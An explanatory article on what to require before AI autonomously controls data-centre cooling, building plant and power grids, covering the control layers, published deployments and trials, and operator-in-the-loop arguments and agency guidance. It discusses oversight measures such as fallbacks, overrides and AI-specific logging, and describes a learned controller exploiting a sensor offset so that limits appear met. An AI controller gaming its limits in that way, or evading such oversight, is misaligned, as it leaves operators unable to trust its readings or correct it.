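# Safety requirements for autonomous AI control of buildings, data centre cooling and power grids

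## How buildings, data centres and grids are controlled

Autonomous AI control of buildings and energy systems means software that learns or plans and runs physical equipment without a person approving each step. In large buildings and data centres, this equipment is mostly for cooling: chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers. On power grids, it is generators, batteries and lines, and control also extends to large customers who can cut their consumption on request. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitors or controls such equipment operational technology (OT). They automated most of this equipment long before machine learning, so an AI system is added to several existing layers of control, each with its own speed and scope. The evidence that should be required before it acts alone depends a good deal on which layer it joins.

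### A cooling decision, from sensor to cut-out

A chiller plant makes cold water, which runs through coils in the air handlers, the big fan units that supply air to the rooms. The water picks up heat there and returns warmer. It typically enters the chiller at 54°F (12°C) and leaves at 44°F (7°C), according to *Liquid-Chilling Systems*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and cooling engineers. The chiller's compressor moves the heat into a second water loop, which carries it to cooling towers outdoors. Data centres use similar plant with a steadier load. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) notes that demand in a commercial building varies with occupancy, while demand in a Google data centre tends to stay fairly level.

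When an office floor fills up on a warm afternoon, the cooling system responds with a chain of adjustments that ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization* describes. The room warms, and a damper opens to admit more cool air. Pressure in the supply duct drops, so the fan speeds up. With more air passing over it, the cooling coil can no longer keep the supply air cold enough, so a valve opens to send the coil more chilled water. The pump speeds up, the chiller works harder, and the tower fans turn faster to shed the extra heat. Local control loops make all these adjustments without anyone having to make a decision. Each loop moves a device to hold one measurement at a target value, called the setpoint.

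Choosing the setpoints is a separate job called supervisory control. In most large buildings, this is done by the building management system (BMS), the computer system that monitors and controls heating, cooling and ventilation. The BMS follows a "sequence of operations", a set of written rules for when to switch equipment on and which setpoints to give it. ASHRAE (2021) published a model sequence with a simple rule for chilled water. Air handlers that need more cooling send requests over the network, and the BMS uses these to adjust a number between 0 and 100 per cent. Every five minutes it subtracts two points, and if more than two requests are outstanding, it adds three points for each request beyond the second, up to a maximum of seven points. As the number rises from 0 to 50, the BMS raises the pump pressure. From 50 to 100, it lowers the water temperature from a maximum, typically 60°F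 (16°C), to the coldest that the chillers allow. When there are few requests, the number falls and the plant gradually becomes cheaper to run.

If the floor needs more cooling than the running chillers can give, the sequence starts another one. The new pump ramps up slowly so that the flow through the running machines does not change suddenly. When a large chiller replaces a small one, the small one keeps running for five minutes while the sequence checks that the large one works. The water setpoint stays fixed for at least 15 minutes while the plant settles. In very large buildings, a distant pressure sensor sends its target over the network to the controller beside the pumps. If the link fails, that controller holds the last value it received rather than running the pumps at full or minimum speed.

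The new setpoint reaches the chiller's own controller, which adjusts vanes or compressor speed until the temperature of the water leaving the chiller matches it. Below this controller are the safety cut-outs, of which ASHRAE lists about ten. They stop the compressor if, for example, the leaving water gets too close to freezing, the water stops flowing, the motor is overloaded or the oil pressure is low. For excess pressure in the condenser, there is usually a dedicated switch that breaks the chiller's main run circuit, so the shutdown needs no software. Many of the other cut-outs now run as algorithms in the chiller's microprocessor, which makes them less independent than a dedicated switch, though they are still separate from the BMS.

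Cut-outs protect the chiller itself. They don't trip when a setpoint is well within the chiller's range but too warm for a server hall, and when they do trip, they stop the cooling.

### A grid decision, from forecast to relay

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The generators in a connected region turn in step, and the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees North American grid reliability, treats the whole region as one large machine. The machine's speed is the grid frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, frequency rises. Small mismatches are constant. If a large shortfall went uncorrected, frequency would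 keep falling until the remaining load shrank to match the remaining supply, and by then outages might be cascading across the region.

Take an ordinary evening peak. The day before, forecasters estimate demand hour by hour, and the grid operator schedules the plants to meet it. Nearer the time comes dispatch, the decision on which generators, batteries and flexible loads run, and at what power. The forecast will be wrong by some amount. Automatic generation control, software in the control centre, corrects for this. At least every six seconds it computes the "area control error", which, leaving out small meter corrections, is

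ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, sets how much the area owes its neighbours in support of frequency. NERC works through a case. An area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in, and frequency stands at 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 MW and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high. The software sends raise or lower signals to generators, and human operators watch the same number and step in with purchases, reserves or direct instructions.

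A large generator fails somewhere in an interconnection every day. When one does, the inertia of the remaining rotors slows the fall in frequency. Governors, devices on each generator that work like a car's cruise control, add power without waiting for an outside signal. In an example from the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. Governors only halt the decline, and automatic generation control and the operators then take some minutes to bring frequency back to 60 hertz. If frequency falls too far before it recovers, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through power electronics and may have no natural inertia, though their controls can imitate it with varying success.

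Short circuits require an even faster response. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line or machine, and when the readings fit a fault, it trips a circuit breaker to isolate the damaged part without any human involvement. Texas RE, the reliability body for Texas, also counts the sensors, communication links, station batteries and trip circuits as parts of the protection system. This makes sense because a relay can't isolate a fault if its battery is dead. During the fault, nearby generators cannot export their full power, so their rotors accelerate. After the fault is cleared, the grid must absorb the extra energy the rotors gained. If the fault lasts longer than a critical clearing time, the grid cannot absorb enough of that energy and the generator falls out of step. *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), from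 ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, uses 150 milliseconds as its example of a standard clearing time.

Grid engineers also require the system to keep working after the loss of any one element, a rule they call N−1. *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* discusses a version of the US planning test in which planners simulate a fault that removes a generator, a transmission circuit or a transformer, and the rest of the system must still reliably meet projected demand. The rule limits how much of the grid's capacity operators can use. If two identical lines feed a town and each can carry 100 MW, the operator plans for the pair to carry 100 MW, not 200, because either line may suddenly have to carry everything. When a dispatch breaks the rule, every meter reads normal until an element fails, so operators have to simulate failures to find the problem.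 Limits on measured quantities would therefore not be enough to keep an AI that runs dispatch within the rule.

The table compares the layers. The grid figures come from NERC and ENTSO-E, and the cooling figures come from ASHRAE and from Luo and colleagues.

| Layer | Time scale | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: protective relay and breaker | About 150 milliseconds to clear a fault | Fixed logic, no person |
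| Grid: inertia | 0–12 seconds | Physics |
| Grid: governors | 10–60 seconds | Local controllers |
| Grid: automatic generation control | 1–10 minutes | Control-centre software, with operators |
| Grid: reserves and rescheduling | 10 minutes to hours | Operators and planning software |
| Cooling: safety cut-out | As soon as a reading crosses its limit | Switch or chiller controller |
| Cooling: water flow reaching a new setpoint | About 5 minutes | Local control loop |
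| Cooling: choice of setpoints | Every 5 minutes | BMS rules, or an AI |
| Cooling: change of chillers | 5–15 minutes or more | BMS rules, or an AI |
| Cooling: order in which chillers take turns | Weeks | Plant staff |

### Where an AI system can sit

An AI has the least control when it only advises the operator. It reads the data and recommends a setpoint or a dispatch, and the operator decides whether to enter it.

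A supervisory controller writes the setpoints itself. Google has used one to cool its data centres, and Luo and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind and Google, installed another at two commercial sites. Their AI had about one minute in each five-minute cycle to choose an action. The BMS kept its own safety checks and could alter the action before passing it on. Its makers had modified it to switch safely between the AI and the old rule-based sequence, which served as the fallback controller, the conventional system that takes over when the AI is off or fails. Everything below the setpoints, including local loops and cut-outs, stayed the same.

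A direct controller replaces the local loop and drives the valve, fan or inverter. This is rarer, but some industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing and spotting anomalies, according to joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies.

AI is also used inside the protection system. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection and Control* (2023), from the IEEE's committee of relay engineers (PSRC), describes a commercial relay that contains a neural network. After a fault on one of a line's three phases, the relay opens that phase alone, waits up to a second or so, and recloses it. Sometimes the two healthy phases feed a lingering arc through the air, and reclosing onto the arc fails and trips the whole line. The network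 estimates from the voltage waveform whether the arc has gone out. Its designers trained it on simulations and on fault records from customers around the world. Its estimate counts as one vote among several, alongside conventional tests of harmonics and voltage angle. The committee sees promise in further uses, such as detecting faults that draw very little current and predicting instability across a network, and suggests that AI complement conventional methods there. It explains that protection engineers have long preferred simple models whose physics they can follow, and it opposes replacing proven methods without clear justification, even where those methods occasionally fail.

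### Three kinds of controller

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by rewarding the results of its actions. In the system that Luo and colleagues built, the state *s* is 50 sensor readings, the action *a* is the only 12 values the controller can change (setpoints and on/off commands), and the reward *r* is minus the energy that the plant uses over the next five minutes. The aim is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. Operating limits on actions, x ≤ a ≤ y, always hold because the software discards any action outside the range. Limits on later sensor readings, c(s) ≤ u, depend on a learned prediction of how the plant will respond, so they hold only if that prediction is right.

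Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan ahead. ASHRAE describes an MPC controller for a building that makes ice at night and melts it for cooling by day. About every half hour, the controller uses electricity prices and a forecast of the cooling load to compute the cheapest charging plan for the next 24 hours. It carries out only the first step, then recomputes the plan. Like RL, it can set only a short list of numbers, each within bounds. Engineers can inspect the model, whereas they usually cannot usefully inspect a neural network. However, somebody has to build and maintain a model for every building, and Luo and colleagues cite this work as a reason for choosing RL.

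A language-model agent is a large language model, trained mainly on text, that reads data, plans and acts through software tools. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. The agent's tools determine what it can affect. With read-only access to alarm logs, it can only advise. With permission to write setpoints, it becomes a supervisory controller. With permission to edit schedules or control code, it can change things that RL and MPC controllers normally cannot, and its possible actions are no longer a fixed list of numbers that an engineer can put bounds on. The two agencies say language models are used mostly in the business networks above the plant, and advise that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

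### Safety and security

In the agencies' guidance, safety means functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The pressure switch on the chiller is an example. Security means cybersecurity, which keeps information and systems confidential, intact and available, for example through passwords on the BMS. A plant can have one without the other. Even a perfectly secure controller may freeze a chiller because of a bad prediction, and a well-designed cut-out does not keep intruders off the network. Both are at stake when an attacker manipulates an AI's data or instructions to get past a safety measure. Relay engineers use "security" to mean that a relay does not trip falsely, which they trade off against "dependability", meaning that it trips when it should. Here security always means cybersecurity.

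### Four positions

People who work on these systems disagree about what to require before an AI acts alone. Some would let it choose any setpoints within operating limits that engineers fix in advance, as long as a fallback controller is ready. Others want the AI to advise and a person to decide, especially on the grid. A third group wants proof or certification first, for example a mathematical guarantee for a safety filter. This filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. A fourth group would delegate to language-model agents, arguing that they can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

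Much of the disagreement is about factual questions: whether limits and tests catch the failures that actually occur, whether a person or a backup controller can take over in the time that the physics allows, and whether language-model agents fail in ways that older controllers could not. The answers matter more for a power grid, where a failure can black out a region, than for an office, where it may only make the air stuffy. They also affect whether current laws and standards require enough.

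## The case for autonomy inside fixed limits

Supporters of this position point out that a BMS already changes setpoints every few minutes without a person approving them. An AI that takes over this job replaces one program with another, while the local loops, cut-outs and existing rules stay in place. Supporters argue that if those layers can contain a bad choice by the BMS, they can contain one by the AI, and that requiring a person to approve each action would add delay but little safety.

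The old rules also waste energy. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* explains that engineers tune conventional controls with margins for the worst case, so the supply air may be colder than the servers need and the fans may run fast regardless of the computing load. A controller that adjusts more closely to actual conditions can reduce those margins and waste less energy.

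### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google's first system, which Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), only gave advice. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not breach an operating limit. Google (2016) tested the system on a live data centre, switching the recommendations on and off, and reported 40 per cent less energy for cooling. This reduced the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15 per cent. A site that started at 1.12 would end at about 1.10. Data Centre Magazine (2026) misreported this as a 15 per cent improvement in PUE as a whole, which would take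 the same site below 1, the lowest PUE possible.

Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer. But they told DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that the work took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without it. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao) announced a system that acts directly. Every five minutes, cloud software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would change energy use. It picks the combination predicted to use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it and carries it out. The system makes 288 decisions a day,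 which would be tedious to approve by hand.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and drops those with low confidence.
- Two layers verify the chosen action. The cloud software compares it with a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system compares it with a list of its own.
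- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches continuously for violations of the safety constraints.
- If the AI does violate one, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- The transfer is gradual, so the equipment gets no sudden change.
- The site's ordinary rules stay available as a backup.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands supersede the AI's.

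The confidence estimate is the only safeguard that depends on how accurately the networks gauge their own uncertainty. The local check, the backup rules and the override would still work if the networks' predictions were worthless, which is the main argument for autonomy. However, the announcement doesn't include the thresholds or how often the plant fell back to its old rules. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished.

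Google also kept the AI to a narrower operating range than the plant could handle, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Google reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. One operator was struck that the AI had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal. Google measured these gains against the plant's past performance, so other changes at the sites may account for part of them.

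### How the 2022 algorithm chooses

In their paper on the two commercial sites, Luo and colleagues describe much of what Google left out in 2018. They call their core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. In each cycle, the controller turns 50 sensor readings into 12 settings in four steps.

The software begins by sampling candidate actions. Most are close to the current settings, for fine tuning, and a few are further away. Each has to satisfy 59 constraints on the actions themselves, such as keeping a chiller's water setpoint between 40°F and 52°F (4°C and 11°C). The software caps the list at 100,000 candidates.

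Next, it uses an ensemble of ten neural networks to predict what each candidate would do over the following 15 minutes. The networks have the same design, but each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. Each network predicts the plant's energy use and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings with limits will reach. The predictions tend to differ more when the training data contain few similar situations, so their standard deviation serves as a measure of uncertainty.

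The third step is the safety test. A candidate survives only if, for every limited reading,

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation, u the limit, and α a number that sets how cautious the test is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. (For a lower limit, the test works the other way round.) Finally, the controller picks the survivor with the lowest predicted energy, again adding α standard deviations so that it favours savings it is sure of.

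Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F, and three candidates remain. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Peak temperature, mean ± SD | Mean + SD | Power, mean ± SD | Mean + SD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.4 ± 0.3°F | 44.7°F | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.1 ± 1.2°F | 45.3°F | 370 ± 15 kW | 385 kW | Rejected |
| C | 43.8 ± 0.4°F | 44.2°F | 395 ± 30 kW | 425 kW | Allowed |

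B has the lowest mean predicted power, and its mean predicted temperature is below both the limit and A's. The controller rejects B because the networks' predictions of the water temperature differ too much. C has a lower mean predicted power than A, but the controller ranks it below A because its saving is less certain.

One standard deviation is a thin margin. If the errors followed a bell curve and the ensemble estimated their size correctly, a candidate that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues could accept this because the sites tolerated small violations of the limits on sensor readings, and the BMS and the chillers' cut-outs provided backup protection. When no candidate passes, the plant goes back to its old rules.

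They also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, and left the other decisions to the learned part of the system. A chiller was not to switch on or off more than once in two hours, so the number running had consequences far beyond a 15-minute prediction.

### Experiments on a live plant

About 5 per cent of the time, or some 14 times a day on a five-minute cycle, the controller deliberately tries something other than its best guess to find out, for example, whether a different pump setting saves energy. It can learn little about this from the records of the conventional sequence, which does much the same thing whenever conditions are the same. Networks trained on those records sometimes made no use of the actions at all.

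In these exploratory steps, the controller favours candidates with uncertain energy use by subtracting the standard deviation from the predicted power instead of adding it. It then picks a candidate at random, with better odds for lower scores. In the example, A would score 390 kW and C 365 kW, so C becomes the more likely choice. B remains excluded because the safety test comes first. The controller can therefore risk a higher electricity bill, but only with actions that are fairly certain to keep the temperature within limits. Each day, the software retrains the networks on all the data collected so far.

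Google researchers had already explored more boldly on a server floor. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, replaced the local controllers of many dozens of air handlers with one MPC system that drove the fans and water valves directly. It started with a model that predicted no change whatever anyone did. For three hours, every fan and valve followed a random walk:

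u(t+1) = max(u<sub>min</sub>, min(u<sub>max</sub>, u(t) + v)), with v drawn at random between −Δ and Δ

Here u is a fan speed or valve opening, u<sub>min</sub> and u<sub>max</sub> bound a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and Δ limits the change in any 30-second step to protect the hardware. The system fitted a linear model of temperatures and pressures to data from operation within these limits, then used the model to plan.

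To test the value of exploration, Lazic and colleagues ran the same planner for about a day with each of three models. The model trained on the three exploratory hours gave an average control cost of 110 in their units. A model trained on a week of ordinary records gave 118, despite having 56 times as much data. A third, trained on three hours of the controller following its own best guesses without deliberate exploration, gave 140. The comparison is short, but it supports the claim that a few hours of bounded experiment can produce a better model than a week of ordinary records.

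The system cut the dollar cost by 6 per cent compared with the old local controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9 per cent when it directly controlled the air in front of the servers. The old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues say longer experiments would be needed to measure the saving precisely.

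### The trials of 2022

Luo and colleagues ran the best-designed comparison. They used two sites, a university chiller plant that served several buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and the conventional control sequence alternated daily for about three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch so that lingering effects from one controller would not affect the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

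The AI used about 9 per cent less energy than the conventional sequence at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane, which supplied the building controls, had already tuned that sequence, so the saving over an average plant would probably be larger. The AI kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the conventional sequence did. It saved most in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had spare capacity and there were more ways to run them. Some of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, a trade-off for which the conventional sequence used a fixed setting.

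In both trials, a learned controller beat a well-tuned conventional one on the same plant in comparable weather, which Google's 2018 figures cannot establish. However, both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the team fixed software and adjusted constraints while they ran, so the results do not show how an unattended system would perform in a heatwave.

### Does Google's 2018 system count as reinforcement learning?

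People often cite Google's data centres as proof that reinforcement learning (RL) works on real equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and Data Centre Magazine both describe the system that way. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL and not predictive control, though he does count the 2022 trials.

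The sources differ on whether DeepMind's system used reinforcement learning (RL). Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict and software that picks the best prediction, and they never use the term. Lazic and colleagues, writing at Google the same year, call DeepMind's earlier work a predictive model of PUE. But Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, present their RL algorithm as closely related to that earlier work. With a horizon of 15 minutes, the two methods differ little anyway.

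Whether the controller experiments matters more for safety than how it is labelled. The 2018 announcement mentions no deliberate exploration and says that the software discards low-confidence actions. Google's record is therefore evidence for letting a learned controller act alone, but only weak evidence for letting it experiment.

### Learning without experiments on the plant

Meta trains its controller on a simulator instead. Its data centres cool servers with outside air, within an envelope of 65–85°F (18–30°C) and 13–80 per cent relative humidity. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the AI sets only the supply airflow, while the temperature and humidity limits stay fixed. It starts from real historical conditions, tries actions in a physics-based model of the building, and learns from those that score best. The simulator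 can also produce weather and loads that have never occurred at the site.

The method depends on an accurate simulator. Meta (2022) checked the simulator against 24 random dates in 2021 and found an average error of 1.3°F (0.7°C) in the supply air temperature. That is small compared with the 20-degree allowed range, but it would matter to a controller operating close to its limits. In a pilot that began in 2021, the AI controlled the airflow setpoint directly. Meta reports that supply fan energy use fell by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and that temperatures stayed within specification throughout.

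A third option is offline RL, which learns only from past records. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it during 2024 in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. Their controller set the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit. Training penalised actions that strayed far from those in the records, and a model with some physics built in helped the controller handle conditions that the records barely covered. The operator let it run 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all 11.

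Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14–21 per cent over 2,000 hours, with no violation of any safety or operating limit. By a common statistical rule of thumb, that record is still compatible with a true rate as high as one violation every 670 hours, or about one a month. They compared hand-picked periods with similar server loads, which is a weaker method than alternating days. The savings are also a percentage of a small amount of energy. In one room, the air-cooling units' consumption fell from about 4.4 per cent of the servers' consumption to 3.4 per cent.

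Unlike the controller in the 2022 trials, this one limits temperature through a penalty in its reward and does not filter out actions predicted to overheat an aisle. The penalty for each sensor is proportional to ln(1 + e<sup>T−ρ</sup>), where T is the aisle temperature and ρ the threshold. The logarithm rises from about 0.007 at five degrees below the threshold to 0.7 at the threshold and 5 at five degrees above it. A large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty, so it discourages overheating without forbidding it. The MPC system on Google's server floor had hard bounds on fans and valves, but it too only penalised missing the target temperature. With designs like these, any hard limit on temperature has to come from another layer.

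The table shows how much the savings depend on what each team measured and what they compared it with. Every figure comes from people who built or ran the system.

| System | What the AI sets | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Cooling plant settings | 12%, later about 30%, of energy per unit of cooling | The plant's own past |
| Google server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | Fans and valves | About 9% of the floor's cooling cost | About a day of AI against a week of old controllers |
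| Two commercial sites (Luo and colleagues) | 12 chiller plant settings | 9% and 13% of plant energy | Alternate days, matched for weather and load |
| Meta pilot (Meta) | Supply airflow | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | The BMS's own airflow setpoint |
| Chinese data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | Fans and valves of up to 11 units a room | 14–21% of air-cooling energy relative to server energy | Selected periods with similar server load |

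### What runs on its own in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to establish how many plants run this way today. Meta wrote in September 2024 that it was rolling its controller out to its existing data centres and expected significant savings over the next couple of years. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine still treated Google's system as the industry's most visible deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review from September, says that very large operators have used learned models to tune cooling setpoints, but that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves. Zhan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most data centres still relied on conventional, hand-tuned controllers.

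Su and colleagues list several smaller deployments. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, cut annual electricity use by nearly 12 per cent in pilots at small data centres. In a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe, RL agents reportedly cut heating and cooling costs by 54 per cent. That figure has no controlled comparison behind it and is far higher than the others. The Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy tune four gas turbines using RL and a digital model of the machine.

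*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) proposes even smaller steps, using a year of measurements from the Frontier supercomputer to identify "safe, auditable micro-actions" for its cooling plant. The work does not yet provide evidence from live control.

The published evidence therefore supports autonomy in cooling, with modest savings and few reported violations, but it offers weaker support for claims about how common or durable such systems are. Rawat likewise describes the 2022 trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

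### What this position would require

A rule based on these deployments would limit the AI to a written list of settings, each with a range and a maximum step. The plant's own control system would check every action against limits that the AI cannot edit. The conventional control sequence would be kept working and take over when the AI breaks a limit or finds no acceptable action, though how well such handovers work is a separate question. Any experiments would stay within the same limits, at a rate the owner has agreed to. The AI's authority would start small and grow with evidence, as it did when the Chinese operator handed over its cooling units in stages. The owner would keep comparing the AI with the old controller under similar conditions to see whether the AI brings any benefit in return for the risk.

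Rawat's survey of real-world reinforcement learning reaches a compatible conclusion using evidence from other industries. In the successful deployments, the learner had limited control within a system that already worked, and its mistakes were bounded and reversible. Rawat rules out live exploration where a single mistake could be catastrophic and no safeguard would catch it.

This makes writing the limits demanding work. At the commercial sites, Luo and colleagues needed 24 limits on sensor readings as well as the 59 on actions. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. One temperature limit was calculated through nested minimums and maximums from six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager. Someone also had to decide how large a violation should switch the AI off.

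It also matters which sensor a limit applies to. At one of the sites, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the master sensor and saved energy. A 45°F cap on the setpoint would have blocked this correction. But if the master thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have sent out water 2°F too warm while every limit appeared to be met.

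The limits are harder to write for a power grid, because checking the N−1 rule would require simulating the loss of each important element before every action. Su and colleagues favour RL for many grid tasks but advise against it for core dispatch, because even RL methods designed for safety may occasionally breach a constraint. They also rule it out for protective relays, because no training is guaranteed to cover every fault and the response might come too late.

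## The case for AI that advises and operators who decide

A cooling plant loses a little efficiency when its control system rejects an AI's choice and goes back to its old rules, but grid operators sometimes have to decide which customers to cut off. Many people responsible for grids and for the security of operational technology (OT) therefore want AI to do the calculations and a person to make the control decision.

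PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. During a storm in 2022, it ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before anything else failed, because of the risk of cascading outages. PJM's tools suit the typical case, in which one possible failure would break one limit. This time there were 16 transmission outages, ten possible failures to guard against and several limits to respect at once (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers have since proposed a method that calculates how much load to shed to satisfy all the limits, and uses machine learning to suggest alternative sets of local lines to switch off. The method passed its tests, but an internal discussion at PJM suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before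 PJM sent it to a utility.

The software can weigh more combinations than a person could in the same time. But the operator may know things missing from its data, for example that a repair crew is about to restore a line. Checking the software's plan takes a few minutes, and a mistake could black out the wrong district.

### Why operators want the final decision

Walter and colleagues at PJM argue that a grid will eventually reach a state that no model was trained on, and that human judgement matters most in such an emergency. Texas had such an emergency in February 2021, when demand reached 69 GW. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) puts Texas's typical winter peak at 57 GW and its extreme winter peak at 67 GW. A model trained on ordinary winters would have had few, if any, useful examples of such conditions.

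Models can also lose accuracy without an emergency on the grid. When the pandemic closed offices in the spring of 2020, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 per cent, and models trained on earlier years no longer described the load. Walter and colleagues point out that accuracy may decline gradually, which makes it hard to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

The operators on shift in Texas had not seen such a winter either. The case for letting operators decide therefore has to depend on people being able to work out what to do in a new situation from procedures, physics and a phone call to a power station, while a trained model mostly extends old patterns. That is plausible, but PJM supports it with cases and does not measure how well operators do.

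NERC also argued, in its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, that the operator should have the final input. One reason to leave decisions to operators is that it keeps them in practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed.

The position also fits how operators already work. Kroposki uses psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions, in which an experienced person recognises a situation as similar to an earlier one instead of comparing every option. In a control room, the operator sees alarms, recalls a similar case, runs a study or simulation, and then redispatches generators or issues instructions. AI can help with every step before the last by sorting the alarms, finding the similar case and running the simulation.

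Operators need AI's help to keep up with alarms. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a transmission control room receives about 1,000 alarms on a normal day and could have received more than 100,000 a day during the 2021 storm, which is more than one a second. Nobody can read alarms that fast, so supporters of this position can't simply keep AI out of the control room. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, including how it could help with data overload and operators' mental load.

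### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers all critical infrastructure, so it applies to a large cooling plant as well as a grid. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies allow exceptions.

The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it and an AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements. If the AI only makes recommendations, the owner can put them through its existing procedure for approving changes. If the AI updates control logic itself, the agencies want a safety threshold, a reading from a second sensor or a change in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. A person in the loop does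 not help with protective relays, which conventional fixed logic must continue to control.

Every AI system should also have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. AI adds new ways for a plant to fail, and staff need to know in advance how to bypass or replace it. The agencies ask owners to set thresholds for accuracy and safety below which the plant reverts to the fallback. Writing down a threshold beforehand would ease PJM's difficulty with gradual decline, because nobody would have to judge mid-shift whether the model had become bad enough to bypass.

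The agencies advise pushing data out of the OT network to the AI rather than giving the AI standing access to the network. A permanent inward connection for the AI is also a permanent route for an attacker. Where data has to reach business networks, the agencies favour one-way transfers. An AI at the far end of a one-way link can only advise, because it cannot send back a setpoint. Google's 2018 cooling system, which runs in the cloud, needs an inward path that this design would remove.

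The AI's decisions should be logged under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If an AI changes a setpoint through an operator's account, the log will show that the operator did it, and after an accident investigators may question the wrong party or miss a fault in the model. The agencies also want owners to record the AI's inputs and outputs for compliance and forensic analysis.

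The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because the models can hallucinate, giving false but plausible answers. They warn that this could lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or halted production.

That danger remains when the model only advises, because an operator who acts on an invented pressure reading still makes the wrong decision. The agencies therefore also want staff to practise checking the AI's output against an independent source, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. A human decision adds protection only if the operator has information that does not come from the AI.

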